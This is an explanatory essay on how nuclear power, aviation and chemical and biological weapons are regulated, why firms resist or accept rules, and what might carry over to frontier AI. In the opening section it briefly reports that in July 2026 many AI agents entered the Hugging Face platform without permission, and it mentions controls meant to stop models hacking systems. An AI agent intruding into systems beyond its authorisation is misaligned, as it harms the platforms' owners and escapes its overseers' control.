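# How high-hazard industries are regulated, when they accept it, and what could carry over to AI

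## What public oversight of a dangerous industry consists of

Public oversight of an industry is supervision by a government body that can set binding rules, inspect, and stop an activity. Nuclear power plants and airlines have operated under it for decades, and chemical plants admit international weapons inspectors. Most industries resist such supervision when a government proposes it, and the biotechnology industry helped keep weapons inspectors out altogether. People now cite these cases in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* recounts that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The IAEA inspects nuclear material around the world.

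A high-hazard industry is one in which a single failure or misuse can kill many people outside the firm. Those people include airline passengers but not miners who die in their employer's mine. The definition depends on what could happen, so an industry with a good safety record can still qualify. Nuclear power is a high-hazard industry even though a serious reactor accident can end without a major release of dangerous radiation, as one did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. That accident melted about half of the reactor's core, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

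People disagree about whether frontier AI belongs in this class. Röhrlich reports the objection that no hard scientific evidence shows a catastrophic risk from AI comparable to nuclear weapons, and AI has caused no disaster like Hiroshima. In July 2026, a large number of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered the software platform Hugging Face without permission, but this computer intrusion caused no mass casualties. The case for including AI therefore rests mostly on what more capable systems could do.

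### Degrees of oversight

The tools of public oversight range from promises to bans. One sensible way to order them is by how much the state can do to a firm that does not cooperate.

A voluntary pledge gives the state no power. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to act on the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The deadlines came later, and on December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by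 January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company would not break any law by missing the January date.

Under self-regulation, an industry also enforces rules on its own members. American reactor operators, for example, support the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The White House accord is better classed as a pledge because nothing in it lets one signatory discipline another, although Baker Botts describes it as self-regulatory.

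A disclosure duty is the first step that involves the law. The firm may carry on with its business but must tell the authorities certain things about it. Banks have a strict version of this duty. To prevent money laundering, they must monitor transactions and report on them, and regulators fine those that fail to do so. The example comes from *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, on what AI policy could borrow from other sectors.

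Under liability, a firm decides for itself how careful to be and pays for the damage afterward if it was wrong. American nuclear law has an unusual form of liability. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act both provided compensation for injuries and property damage outside the plant and limited how much the plant's licensee can owe.

In an outside audit, someone from another organisation checks the firm's work, as accountants do with the annual accounts of listed companies. The audit's strength depends largely on who picks the auditor and who has to act on the findings. Under the White House accord, the company hires the auditor and its own board committee acts on the findings. A law could give both jobs to a regulator, which would make the same audit much stronger.

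Licensing makes an activity illegal until a regulator has approved it. The first American air regulations, issued on December 31, 1926, required licences for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, for their pilots, and for the mechanics who repaired them. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. Any licensing law introduced after an industry has started operating needs some transitional arrangement, and American aviation was already flying. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's profile of the first federal aviation regulator, reports that owners, pilots and mechanics who applied in time could continue as before until July 1, 1927, while officials worked through the applications.

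In the strictest form of oversight, the state keeps the activity for itself or forbids it to everyone. In the United States, nuclear technology belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency that Congress set up under a 1946 law, until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible. A clear example of prohibition is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids even the possession of chemical weapons.

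The cost to the firm does not always follow this order. An unlimited damages claim can ruin a company that would have survived a licensing procedure. Regimes also combine the instruments. An American reactor operator, for example, holds a licence, has limited liability, and admits inspectors from its own industry.

A statute does not make a regulator effective without staff and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute looked at British regulators of medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications. It found that all of them rest on statute and that none of these sectors treats self-regulation as sufficient. This is limited evidence, because the briefing picked sectors that already had a regulator. Its figures on staff and money are more useful. In 2022 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had about 671 full-time staff and a budget of about £90 million, and the Civil Aviation Authority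 had about 1,270 staff and £140 million. At the time of the briefing, the British government had committed a one-off £100 million over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce.

Oversight also requires independence, which two of the American regimes lacked at first. The 1926 air law made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for fostering air commerce as well as licensing pilots and investigating accidents. The 1954 nuclear law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting were too lax. According to the NRC, the AEC's double role was also widely criticized as a conflict of interest. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and the NRC took over its regulatory work, opening on January 19, 1975.

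### Safety and abstention

An inspector may visit a nuclear plant for safety or for abstention. Safety means keeping a permitted activity from causing an accident. Abstention means checking that a permitted industry is not serving a banned purpose, such as a secret weapons programme.

Safety inspectors and weapons inspectors are in different positions. A reactor operator or an airline also wants to avoid accidents, so it and its regulator mostly disagree about how much safety is enough and who pays for it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC turned its attention to operator training, emergency planning, plants' operating histories, and small equipment failures that can grow into severe accidents, all of which an operator has its own reasons to care about. A weapons inspector has to allow for the possibility that the host is lying and that the evidence it shows is meant to mislead.

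Nuclear vocabulary makes the tasks easy to mix up. *Safeguards*, a glossary entry from American nuclear regulation, gives the word two meanings. Inside the United States it means accounting for nuclear material and physically guarding it. For the IAEA it means verifying that states keep their promises of peaceful use. Safeguards in the international sense do not cover industrial safety, radiation protection or releases to the environment, according to *nuclear safeguards*, an entry in the Estonian online dictionary Sõnaveeb. A plant can therefore have perfect accounts of its uranium and a badly maintained cooling system. The IAEA adds to the confusion by working on both tasks. Its Statute also authorises it to set safety standards, as the IAEA (2018) explains in its safety glossary, although national regulators issue the licences.

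Safety regulators and abstention regimes also differ in their remedies. A safety regulator acts on a firm and can shut a plant. Abstention regimes rest on treaties that bind states, and their inspectors produce findings that someone else has to act on. The European Nuclear Society describes the objective of IAEA safeguards as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons through "early detection" of misuse.

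The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for strong inspection powers, but inspectors cannot close a factory that violates it. Any member state that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The other state has no right to refuse, according to the OPCW's overview, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. If inspectors find a violation, the treaty's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions* allows the conference of member states to suspend the offender's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures, or take grave cases to the United Nations. Closing a factory is a matter for national law, which the treaty requires every member to enact.

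Abstention is hard to verify because the same material, equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, a problem known as dual use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a poison gas in the First World War. An inspector who finds chlorine in a factory cannot tell from that alone what the owner intends. The chemical treaty deals with this by ranking substances in three lists, or schedules, based on their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from India's National Authority CWC. Some verification also covers plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists.

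Röhrlich rejects the claim that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which some critics of the nuclear comparison cite as a difference from AI. Most proliferation crises, she writes, centered on opposing views of where the line lay, and the thresholds came out of long political, legal and technical negotiation. If she is right, the lack of an obvious line in AI is no reason to give up on drawing one, though her account suggests that this will take years, as it did for nuclear technology.

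Frontier AI involves both tasks. The White House accord's internal controls are meant to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which is a safety matter. They also cover biosecurity and chemical threats, where a model may work as designed and the danger comes from the user's intent.

Five regimes supply most of the precedents:

| Regime | Founding date | What prompted it | Who inspects | Can it stop an activity? |
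|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety (United States) | 1954; NRC since 1975 | Opening of nuclear power to private companies; later, criticism of the AEC's double role | NRC | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Nuclear safeguards | 1957 | President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons | IAEA | No; it detects and reports misuse |
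| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Weakness of earlier controls on chemical weapons | OPCW | No; member states can suspend rights or turn to the United Nations |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | A 1925 ban that covered only use | No standing inspectorate | No; a state can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Aviation (United States) | 1926 | Pressure from aviation businesses; fear of crashes | Commerce Department at first, now the FAA | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |

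Both weapons treaties grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using chemical and biological weapons but not making or storing them. Several states also ratified it with reservations about retaliation, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Negotiators separated the two kinds of weapon around 1969. The biological treaty has 15 articles and, for suspected breaches, gives states the right to ask the Security Council to investigate, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The chemical treaty took twelve years to negotiate, according to the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy. It has 24 articles, an annex on verification and another on confidentiality.

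Technical difficulty may not fully explain that gap. VERTIC's *Verification and monitoring of human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins* points out that UN inspectors proved the relevant techniques in Iraq. VERTIC works on treaty verification and favours it for this treaty. Iraq was also a single country under Security Council orders, so its case is weak evidence about routine visits to a commercial biotechnology industry.

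### Four stances that pass for acceptance

Röhrlich observes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime ended up with the instruments that states and the other parties involved were willing to agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones. The attitude of those being regulated therefore shapes the rules, and "the industry accepted it" is too vague a description of that attitude because it can refer to any of four stances.

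An industry may ask for regulation. The FAA says that aviation leaders pressed President Coolidge to sign the 1926 air law because they thought flying would never be as profitable as it could be without federal action. This is the regulator's account of its own origins, so it calls for some caution, but the motive is specific and commercial, which makes it easier to believe.

An industry may also bargain, dropping its opposition in return for something it wants. The terms often appear in the law itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex protects business information during inspections, which is clearly valuable to chemical companies. The cap on nuclear liability also looks like a concession to industry.

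Acquiescence is a weaker form of acceptance, in which the industry neither seeks the rule nor spends much effort fighting it. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. This shows that the supporters, at least, acquiesced, but not that the utilities campaigned for a new regulator.

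A firm may also comply under protest, obeying the rule while it works to weaken or repeal it. This is opposition, unlike the other three stances, which count as acceptance. Obedience alone doesn't show whether a firm accepts a rule or opposes it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation in which Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents from several AI companies. If the companies hand the documents over, that will show they take the agency's legal powers seriously, but little about whether they think it should have them. What an industry did before the rule became law, when it could still refuse with little consequence, is better evidence of acceptance or opposition.

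A company's stance also depends on the regulatory instrument. It can ask for a disclosure duty, bargain over liability and fight a licence in the same year, so signing a voluntary accord is poor evidence that it would accept an inspector with the power to halt its work. A company's request for a rule also doesn't show that the rule would serve the public. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that would work as a "moat" against competitors.

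## Why firms resist regulation and when they accept it

Most firms oppose a new rule when a government first proposes it, usually for commercial reasons, the most obvious being cost. Energy makes up about 20 percent of aluminium smelters' production costs, and the London Metal Exchange sets the price of their metal, so they cannot raise prices to cover a rule that makes electricity more expensive. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) gives this example in a study of American companies' lobbying on climate change.

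Smelters also have reason to worry about foreign rivals that the rule doesn't cover. Noranda Aluminum, an American producer, publicly threatened to move to Mexico if Congress passed a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions. Kennard cites an estimate from the metal producers' trade association that European aluminium production fell by as much as 40 percent after the European Union began carbon trading. The association had a reason to blame the policy, so its estimate is probably best read as an upper limit.

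Getting a licence takes time as well as money. While a company waits for approval, it pays wages and interest on a product it cannot sell, and the delay does the most harm where products go out of date quickly. Companies also worry about inspection, because an inspector has to see a process to check it, and the inspector's notes may reach a competitor.

Firms also fear how a regulator might later use vaguely defined powers. Drahos, in *Breaking ranks* (2025), interviewed oil and gas executives about American rules on leaks of methane, a greenhouse gas. The first rule covered only new wells and equipment, but it obliged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for the far larger stock of existing ones. One executive called it "the camel's nose under the tent". Drahos calls the danger that a company's support for one rule will bring on others "precipitation risk". Regulators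 with discretion may also demand more from firms that have shown, by behaving well, that they can do more, according to a game-theoretic model in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016).

Some managers doubt that officials can do the job. *Public policies in a regulated entrepreneurial setting* (Marcus and Cohen, 2015) draws on interviews in the 1990s with the heads of 19 American energy-efficiency and renewable-energy businesses. Most doubted that policymakers could deliver the changes they wanted, and they found existing policies hard to understand and cumbersome to use. Those policies were supposed to help them, so their doubts are harder to dismiss as an excuse for avoiding costs.

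### Why opponents organise more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that a rule would cost five firms $50 million each and be worth $5 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $500 million and the industry would lose $250 million. Each firm would still have good reason to spend millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an evening campaigning to gain $5, especially if other people might do it for them.

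The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this contrast into a classification. As Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes it, Wilson sorted policy changes by whether they concentrate or disperse costs and benefits. That gives four cells, each with its own kind of politics:

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other, as over telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: a few firms pay and everyone gains a little, as with many safety rules |
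| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: a few gain and everyone pays a little, as with river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics: nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone gains, as with a universal state pension |

The telecommunications and harbour examples come from a Stanford (2001) business school lecture. Safety rules for a high-hazard industry mostly belong in the entrepreneurial cell, because the firms know exactly what they will pay but the people the rules will save do not know who they are. Wilson called the cell entrepreneurial because such a law needs an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who can rouse the public despite Olson's logic, often after a disaster.

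An industry also has to keep its members united, since a firm can benefit from united opposition while leaving the work to others. Drahos found that trade associations and fellow executives were quite effective at this. When the Obama administration wrote the methane rule, a few companies favoured it in private, but none said so in public. Companies that departed from the industry's position on particular provisions got calls from other chief executives or lost their place in trade association discussions. An industry that appears united against a rule may therefore contain more support for it than outsiders can see.

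### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Firms can also try to make a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between firms and consumers in which consumers have to spend resources to organise politically. In the model, firms restrain themselves just enough that consumers don't organise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth $100 million to the public but campaigning for it would cost $40 million, leaving a net gain of $60 million. If firms voluntarily provide slightly more than $60 million of benefit, the public no longer has a reason to campaign. The firms avoid the stricter law, and the public ends up slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won. An earlier version of the paper by Maxwell and colleagues sets out conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off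 and nobody worse off. My example would meet those conditions only if the public could see what it was getting and the firms kept their word.

Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater, a threat they measured by membership in conservation groups. The measure is indirect, since places with many conservationists may also put pressure on firms as neighbours and customers. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* offers more direct evidence from experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which may help explain industry-wide schemes such as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme.

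The strategy can fail, and if a law passes anyway, the firms that restrained themselves run the risk that Lyon and Maxwell describe.

### What a firm compares a rule with

A firm deciding whether to support a rule has to compare it with what will probably happen if it isn't adopted. The firm may prefer no rule at all, but it could end up with something worse than the proposed rule. If p is the chance of that and L is what it would cost the firm, the firm gains from a rule that costs it C when C is less than p × L.

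In a hypothetical industry, a proposed rule would cost every firm $50 million. If the rule is not adopted, there is a 30 percent chance of a ban, which would cost the large firm $1 billion and the small firm $100 million. The large firm supports the rule because it expects to lose $300 million without it, while the small firm opposes it because it expects to lose only $30 million. The large firm would support the rule if the chance of a ban were above 5 percent, but for the small firm the chance would have to be above 50 percent. A legislature could win the small firm's support by scaling the rule to firm size, since a $20 million rule would cost that firm less than its expected loss from a ban.

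This calculation assumes that the rule removes the danger of a ban. If a 25 percent chance remained after the rule passed, the large firm would be paying $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, and would gain nothing by accepting the rule. The threat of a ban must also be hard to reduce by lobbying. If the large firm could spend $10 million to cut the chance of a ban from 30 to 3 percent, its total expected cost would be $40 million, and fighting both measures would be cheaper than accepting the rule.

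Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, gives a broader version of this reasoning and applies it to companies' strategies during the making of the EU's carbon market. In his account, a firm's strategy depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from a policy and whether it feels strong pressure for regulation. A firm that expects to lose opposes the policy when pressure is low. When pressure is high, it hedges by backing a mild version to avoid a harsh one. A firm that expects to gain supports the policy when pressure is high and stays out of the debate when pressure is low.

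Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, distinguish the hedging firm's "strategic support" from the "sincere support" of a firm that profits from the rule itself. The large firm in the invented case is a strategic supporter. It would still prefer no rule, and would go back to opposing one if the threat of a ban disappeared. Vormedal and Meckling expect political pressure to produce strategic support, and changes in markets or existing policy to produce sincere support, which should last longer.

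### Eight conditions of acceptance

Anything that makes a rule cheaper for a firm, adds a benefit, or makes the rule's failure more expensive should move the firm towards acceptance. Eight circumstances can do this:

| Condition | Effect on the firm's comparison |
|---|---|
| A credible worse alternative | The firm expects a harsher rule or a ban if this one fails |
| A reputation shared across the industry | The rule restrains careless firms whose failures hurt everyone |
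| Sales that depend on public trust | The rule reassures customers and so protects revenue |
| Liability relief | The firm gets a limit on the damages it might owe |
| Advantage over rivals | The rule costs competitors more |
| Protected secrets and a hand in the design | Compliance costs less and holds fewer surprises |
| Little commercial stake in what is banned | The firm gives up almost no revenue |
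| Dependence on the state | Opposition puts contracts, permits or subsidies at risk |

Firms may accept regulation to avoid a worse alternative, even one short of a ban. In the 1990s, European makers of PVC plastic lobbied for a self-regulatory programme because the European Commission and Parliament wanted drastic cuts in the industry's use of heavy metals, according to Vormedal and Meckling. A patchwork of local laws can also lead a company that operates in many places to accept a single national rule, which may be cheaper to follow.

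Shared reputation and public trust often go together, but they affect firms through different groups of people. After another company's leak, a gas producer may keep all its customers even though investors and politicians have turned against gas. Food retailers are more vulnerable to their customers' opinions. When European opinion turned against genetically modified food in the mid-1990s, retailers switched from opposing import restrictions to supporting them because they feared losing consumers' trust.

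Firms may accept regulation in direct exchange for liability relief, such as the cap on what American reactor operators can owe. The value of that relief to a firm depends on how large a claim the courts might otherwise allow. A firm that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster, or to win in court, has less to gain from a cap.

A rule can favour some firms over others even when it applies to all of them. After their government required catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a Europe-wide emissions rule that would bind their competitors too. Exemptions can benefit firms even more. The 1977 and 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act set much more lenient sulphur dioxide requirements for existing power plants than for new ones, and many coal-burning producers came to favour extending the regime.

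Firms seeking such an advantage benefit from allies who support the same rule for moral reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained when their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not have to meet or agree on anything except the law. The Baptists made the public argument, so a politician could serve both groups without mentioning the bootleggers.

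A firm that helps design a rule can remove the parts that would hurt it most. Protecting confidential information similarly reduces the harm that inspections could do to a firm, as the confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Both measures can weaken the rule if they go too far.

A ban on chemical weapons costs a paint manufacturer almost nothing in lost sales, but inspections to verify the ban take place in factories that make legitimate products. Manufacturers' lack of a commercial stake in chemical weapons therefore explains their acceptance of the ban better than their acceptance of inspections.

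Dependence on the state pushes a firm to go along with the current government, which may want less regulation. Drahos reports that some oil and gas companies privately told the first Trump administration they opposed its plan to repeal the methane rule, but kept quiet in public to preserve good relations.

The conditions do not carry equal weight, so counting them would not predict a firm's position well. A serious threat of a ban can outweigh the absence of all the other conditions. The conditions are useful because they direct attention to what a firm stood to lose or gain before it took a position.

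### Evidence from climate policy

Some of the best evidence on these conditions comes from climate policy, where companies in the same industry have taken opposite sides. Kennard's explanation is competition. In the model, two firms sell the same product, and a rule of strictness r raises each firm's cost per unit by r/F, where a higher F means that the firm can adapt more cheaply. Each firm then chooses how much to produce. Firm i's profit is

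(α + r(1/Fⱼ − 2/Fᵢ))² / 9

where α reflects demand and j is the rival. The firm's own cost counts twice in this formula and the rival's cost counts once. A stricter rule therefore raises firm i's profit only if it costs the firm less than half as much per unit as it costs the rival. A rule that adds $1 to the firm's unit cost and $3 to the rival's makes the firm richer. If it adds only $1.50 to the rival's, the firm loses.

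Kennard shows that when policymakers help the less prepared firm adapt, the result can be weaker regulation. Their help makes regulation cheaper overall, but it also shrinks the better-prepared firm's advantage, and with it that firm's reason to lobby for regulation.

Kennard tested the main idea on the 2009 climate bill, which passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The data covered 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries, though missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate rivals' costs, Kennard used two measures: the share of a company's competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power, and the share in areas with coal reserves. A company one standard deviation above average on either measure was around 70 percent more likely to lobby for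 the bill, relative to the base rate. The company's own location made little difference.

These results are correlations, and a postcode is a rough guide to a company's costs, but individual cases make the mechanism more believable. Alcoa, which backed the bill, had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70 percent of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter depended on a utility that burned mostly coal. Xcel Energy, the largest utility in Colorado, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants far more, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

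Local business interests seem to have mattered to legislators too. *Who Governs Climate Change?* links business data to votes on the same bill and finds less support in districts with more carbon-intensive firms and more support in those with more clean-technology firms. Public mobilisation could weaken business influence on conservative members.

Drahos followed one methane rule through three administrations, which makes it easier to separate changes in the companies' circumstances from changes in the rule. The study uses 71 confidential interviews with people in companies, trade associations, investment, government and campaign groups, along with internal documents released by a congressional inquiry. Under Obama, the industry was united in opposing the rule. Under Trump, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation while most of the industry backed repeal. In 2021, under Biden, the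 American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest trade association, also declared its support.

The companies that broke with their industry under Trump to support continued federal regulation had several reasons. Detecting and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and some large companies were already doing it. By August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion in assets had asked companies to support the regulation. Several large producers worried that careless operators were damaging natural gas's reputation for everyone, and BP said that voluntary action by a few companies would not solve the problem. Competitors suspected the large companies of wanting to drive out smaller ones, which the supporters denied.

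The trade association's change of position better fits the idea that firms accept regulation when the alternative is worse. The association had supported repeal a few years earlier, when repeal was possible. By 2021 the legal challenges to the EPA's authority had ended and Democrats controlled Congress, so the rule looked certain to return. Internal documents show that the association wanted "a seat at the table" while officials worked out the details.

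Executives may give interviewers the more flattering motive, though Drahos could check some accounts against the documents. The companies also mostly said whether they wanted federal regulation, not how strict it should be. Methane leaks differ from reactor accidents or weapons production in ways that matter here. None of these studies tests the effect of liability relief or of a low commercial stake in a banned product, so the evidence for those conditions has to come from the history of the hazardous industries.

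### Acceptance and capture

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, explain that he treated regulation as a product in a political market. Firms want the state's power to compel people, and politicians want votes, money and jobs for their supporters. Firms often prefer a barrier against new competitors to a subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. Olson's logic of collective action explains why the public rarely offers politicians more than firms do.

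Stigler's own evidence was weak. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on truck weights where railways ran shorter routes and so competed more directly with trucks. This pattern seems to reflect the railways' influence, but a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits, because long rail journeys are common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. His other test, on the licensing of occupations such as dentists and embalmers, gave results that he called "not robust".

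Later events also counted against the general claim. Within about a decade, Congress had deregulated airlines and trucking, and industries were subject to environmental rules they had opposed. Wilson doubted the theory too. He tested it in the late 1970s by sending students to study regulatory agencies, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, called Stigler's claim false in an essay for ProMarket. He pointed to rules that industries had fought, including a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars that officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein worked on such rules, so he is not a neutral judge of the motives behind them. His examples disprove a claim about all regulation, but they don't show how often capture occurs. He accepts that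 companies sometimes seek a rule to stop competitors from underselling them.

Stigler inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference because almost any rule benefits somebody. They define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish capture, a critic has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift.

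A letter that scholars have often cited as proof of capture falls short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway regulator. He predicted that the regulator would come to share the railways' view and shield them from hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter proves only what Olney expected. It is good evidence of why a railway might accept a regulator, but one would have to look at the regulator's decisions to know whether he was right.

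Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but the public still gains on balance. Stigler's followers tended to treat any capture as a reason to deregulate, which makes sense only in the strong case.

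Capture may also depend on an industry's age. Marcus and Cohen surveyed energy businesses in 1994 and 1998 and found that managers viewed public policies more favourably as their companies attracted customers. Young firms may have too little market to protect, and too little experience of government, to use regulation in the way Stigler described. Established firms have the market and the experience, so their requests for rules deserve more suspicion. Sunstein notes that a rule a company wants for selfish reasons can still leave the public better off, and finding out whether it does requires estimating the rule's costs and benefits.

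## Licensing nuclear reactors before they run

American nuclear power never had an unregulated period. It was a government monopoly from 1946 until 1954, when private companies could first own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Electricity companies therefore compared the licence with having no reactor, whereas firms in most other industries compare a proposed licence with the freedom they already have.

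Because the AEC also had to promote nuclear power, its regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold the industry back, according to the NRC's *History*. These aims conflicted in 1956, when the AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts doubted the safety of Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee a permanent place in law and making its reports on licence applications public. In October 1966 a blockage in Fermi 1's cooling system melted some of its fuel, without a dangerous release of radiation.

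Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 and gave the job of developing nuclear energy to a new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor bodies. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) attribute regulatory capture in nuclear power and elsewhere to insufficient separation between regulators and promoters. They mean financial and legal separation as well as separate offices.

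### From application to operation

Under the traditional process, a company gets a construction permit and then an operating licence. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence covering both, and a reactor designer can have a design certified once for use at many sites.

Most applicants start talking to the NRC long before they apply. The reactor designer X-energy and the chemical company Dow began such talks in 2018 about four small reactors for a Dow factory in Texas, according to the Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. The NRC issued the construction permit on November 9, 2026.

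The main document in an application is the safety analysis report. In it the applicant describes the site, the reactor and its safety systems, and calculates what would happen in a set of accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the NRC can refuse a license simply because the applicant hasn't shown that the emergency cooling would work.

NRC engineers then check the analysis, repeat some of the calculations and send the applicant written questions. By the NRC's count, staff spent an average of 179,395 hours, or roughly a hundred person-years, on each of six design certifications, and an average of 89,261 hours on each combined licence. The staff set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation and review the environmental effects separately.

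The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress made permanent in 1957, gives a second opinion. It is valuable because its members are outside experts who are free to disagree with the NRC's staff. In 2020 the committee found a possible flaw in a small reactor designed by the company NuScale. In an emergency, steam would condense into water containing little boron, an element that absorbs neutrons, and that water could flow into the core and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design, and the committee then agreed that the NRC should approve it.

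States, neighbours and campaign groups can challenge particular points in the application before a licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical judges. The law has also required a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects.

A construction permit doesn't allow the owner to run the plant. According to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*, Dow and X-energy still need an operating licence before they can load fuel. This lets the regulator review the plant again once the design is final, but investors risk losing their money after the plant is built. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never entered commercial service, because county and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. The combined licence reduces that risk by settling most questions before construction.

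Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors work there full time. The NRC began stationing these resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and normally assigns at least two to a site. They have an office at the plant and the same access as regular employees, and the operator may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. They watch the control room, observe equipment tests and read the operator's records of faults. The NRC moves them on after at most seven years, partly to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect. In March 2026 the NRC approved a leaner programme of routine inspections, according to Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's magazine.

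Many safety shutdowns need no government order. The licence lists the equipment that must be working and how long the reactor may run without it. If the equipment still isn't working after that time, the operator has to shut the reactor down. The NRC can also order a shutdown, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

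Regulators can hesitate to use this power. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because they suspected cracks in the lid of its reactor vessel. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

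Licensees pay for almost all of this. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, at $317 in the 2024 financial year, and charges each operating reactor an annual fee of about $5 million. These fees give the regulator a steady income without relying heavily on taxpayers. But because it bills by the hour, it collects more money when a review takes longer.

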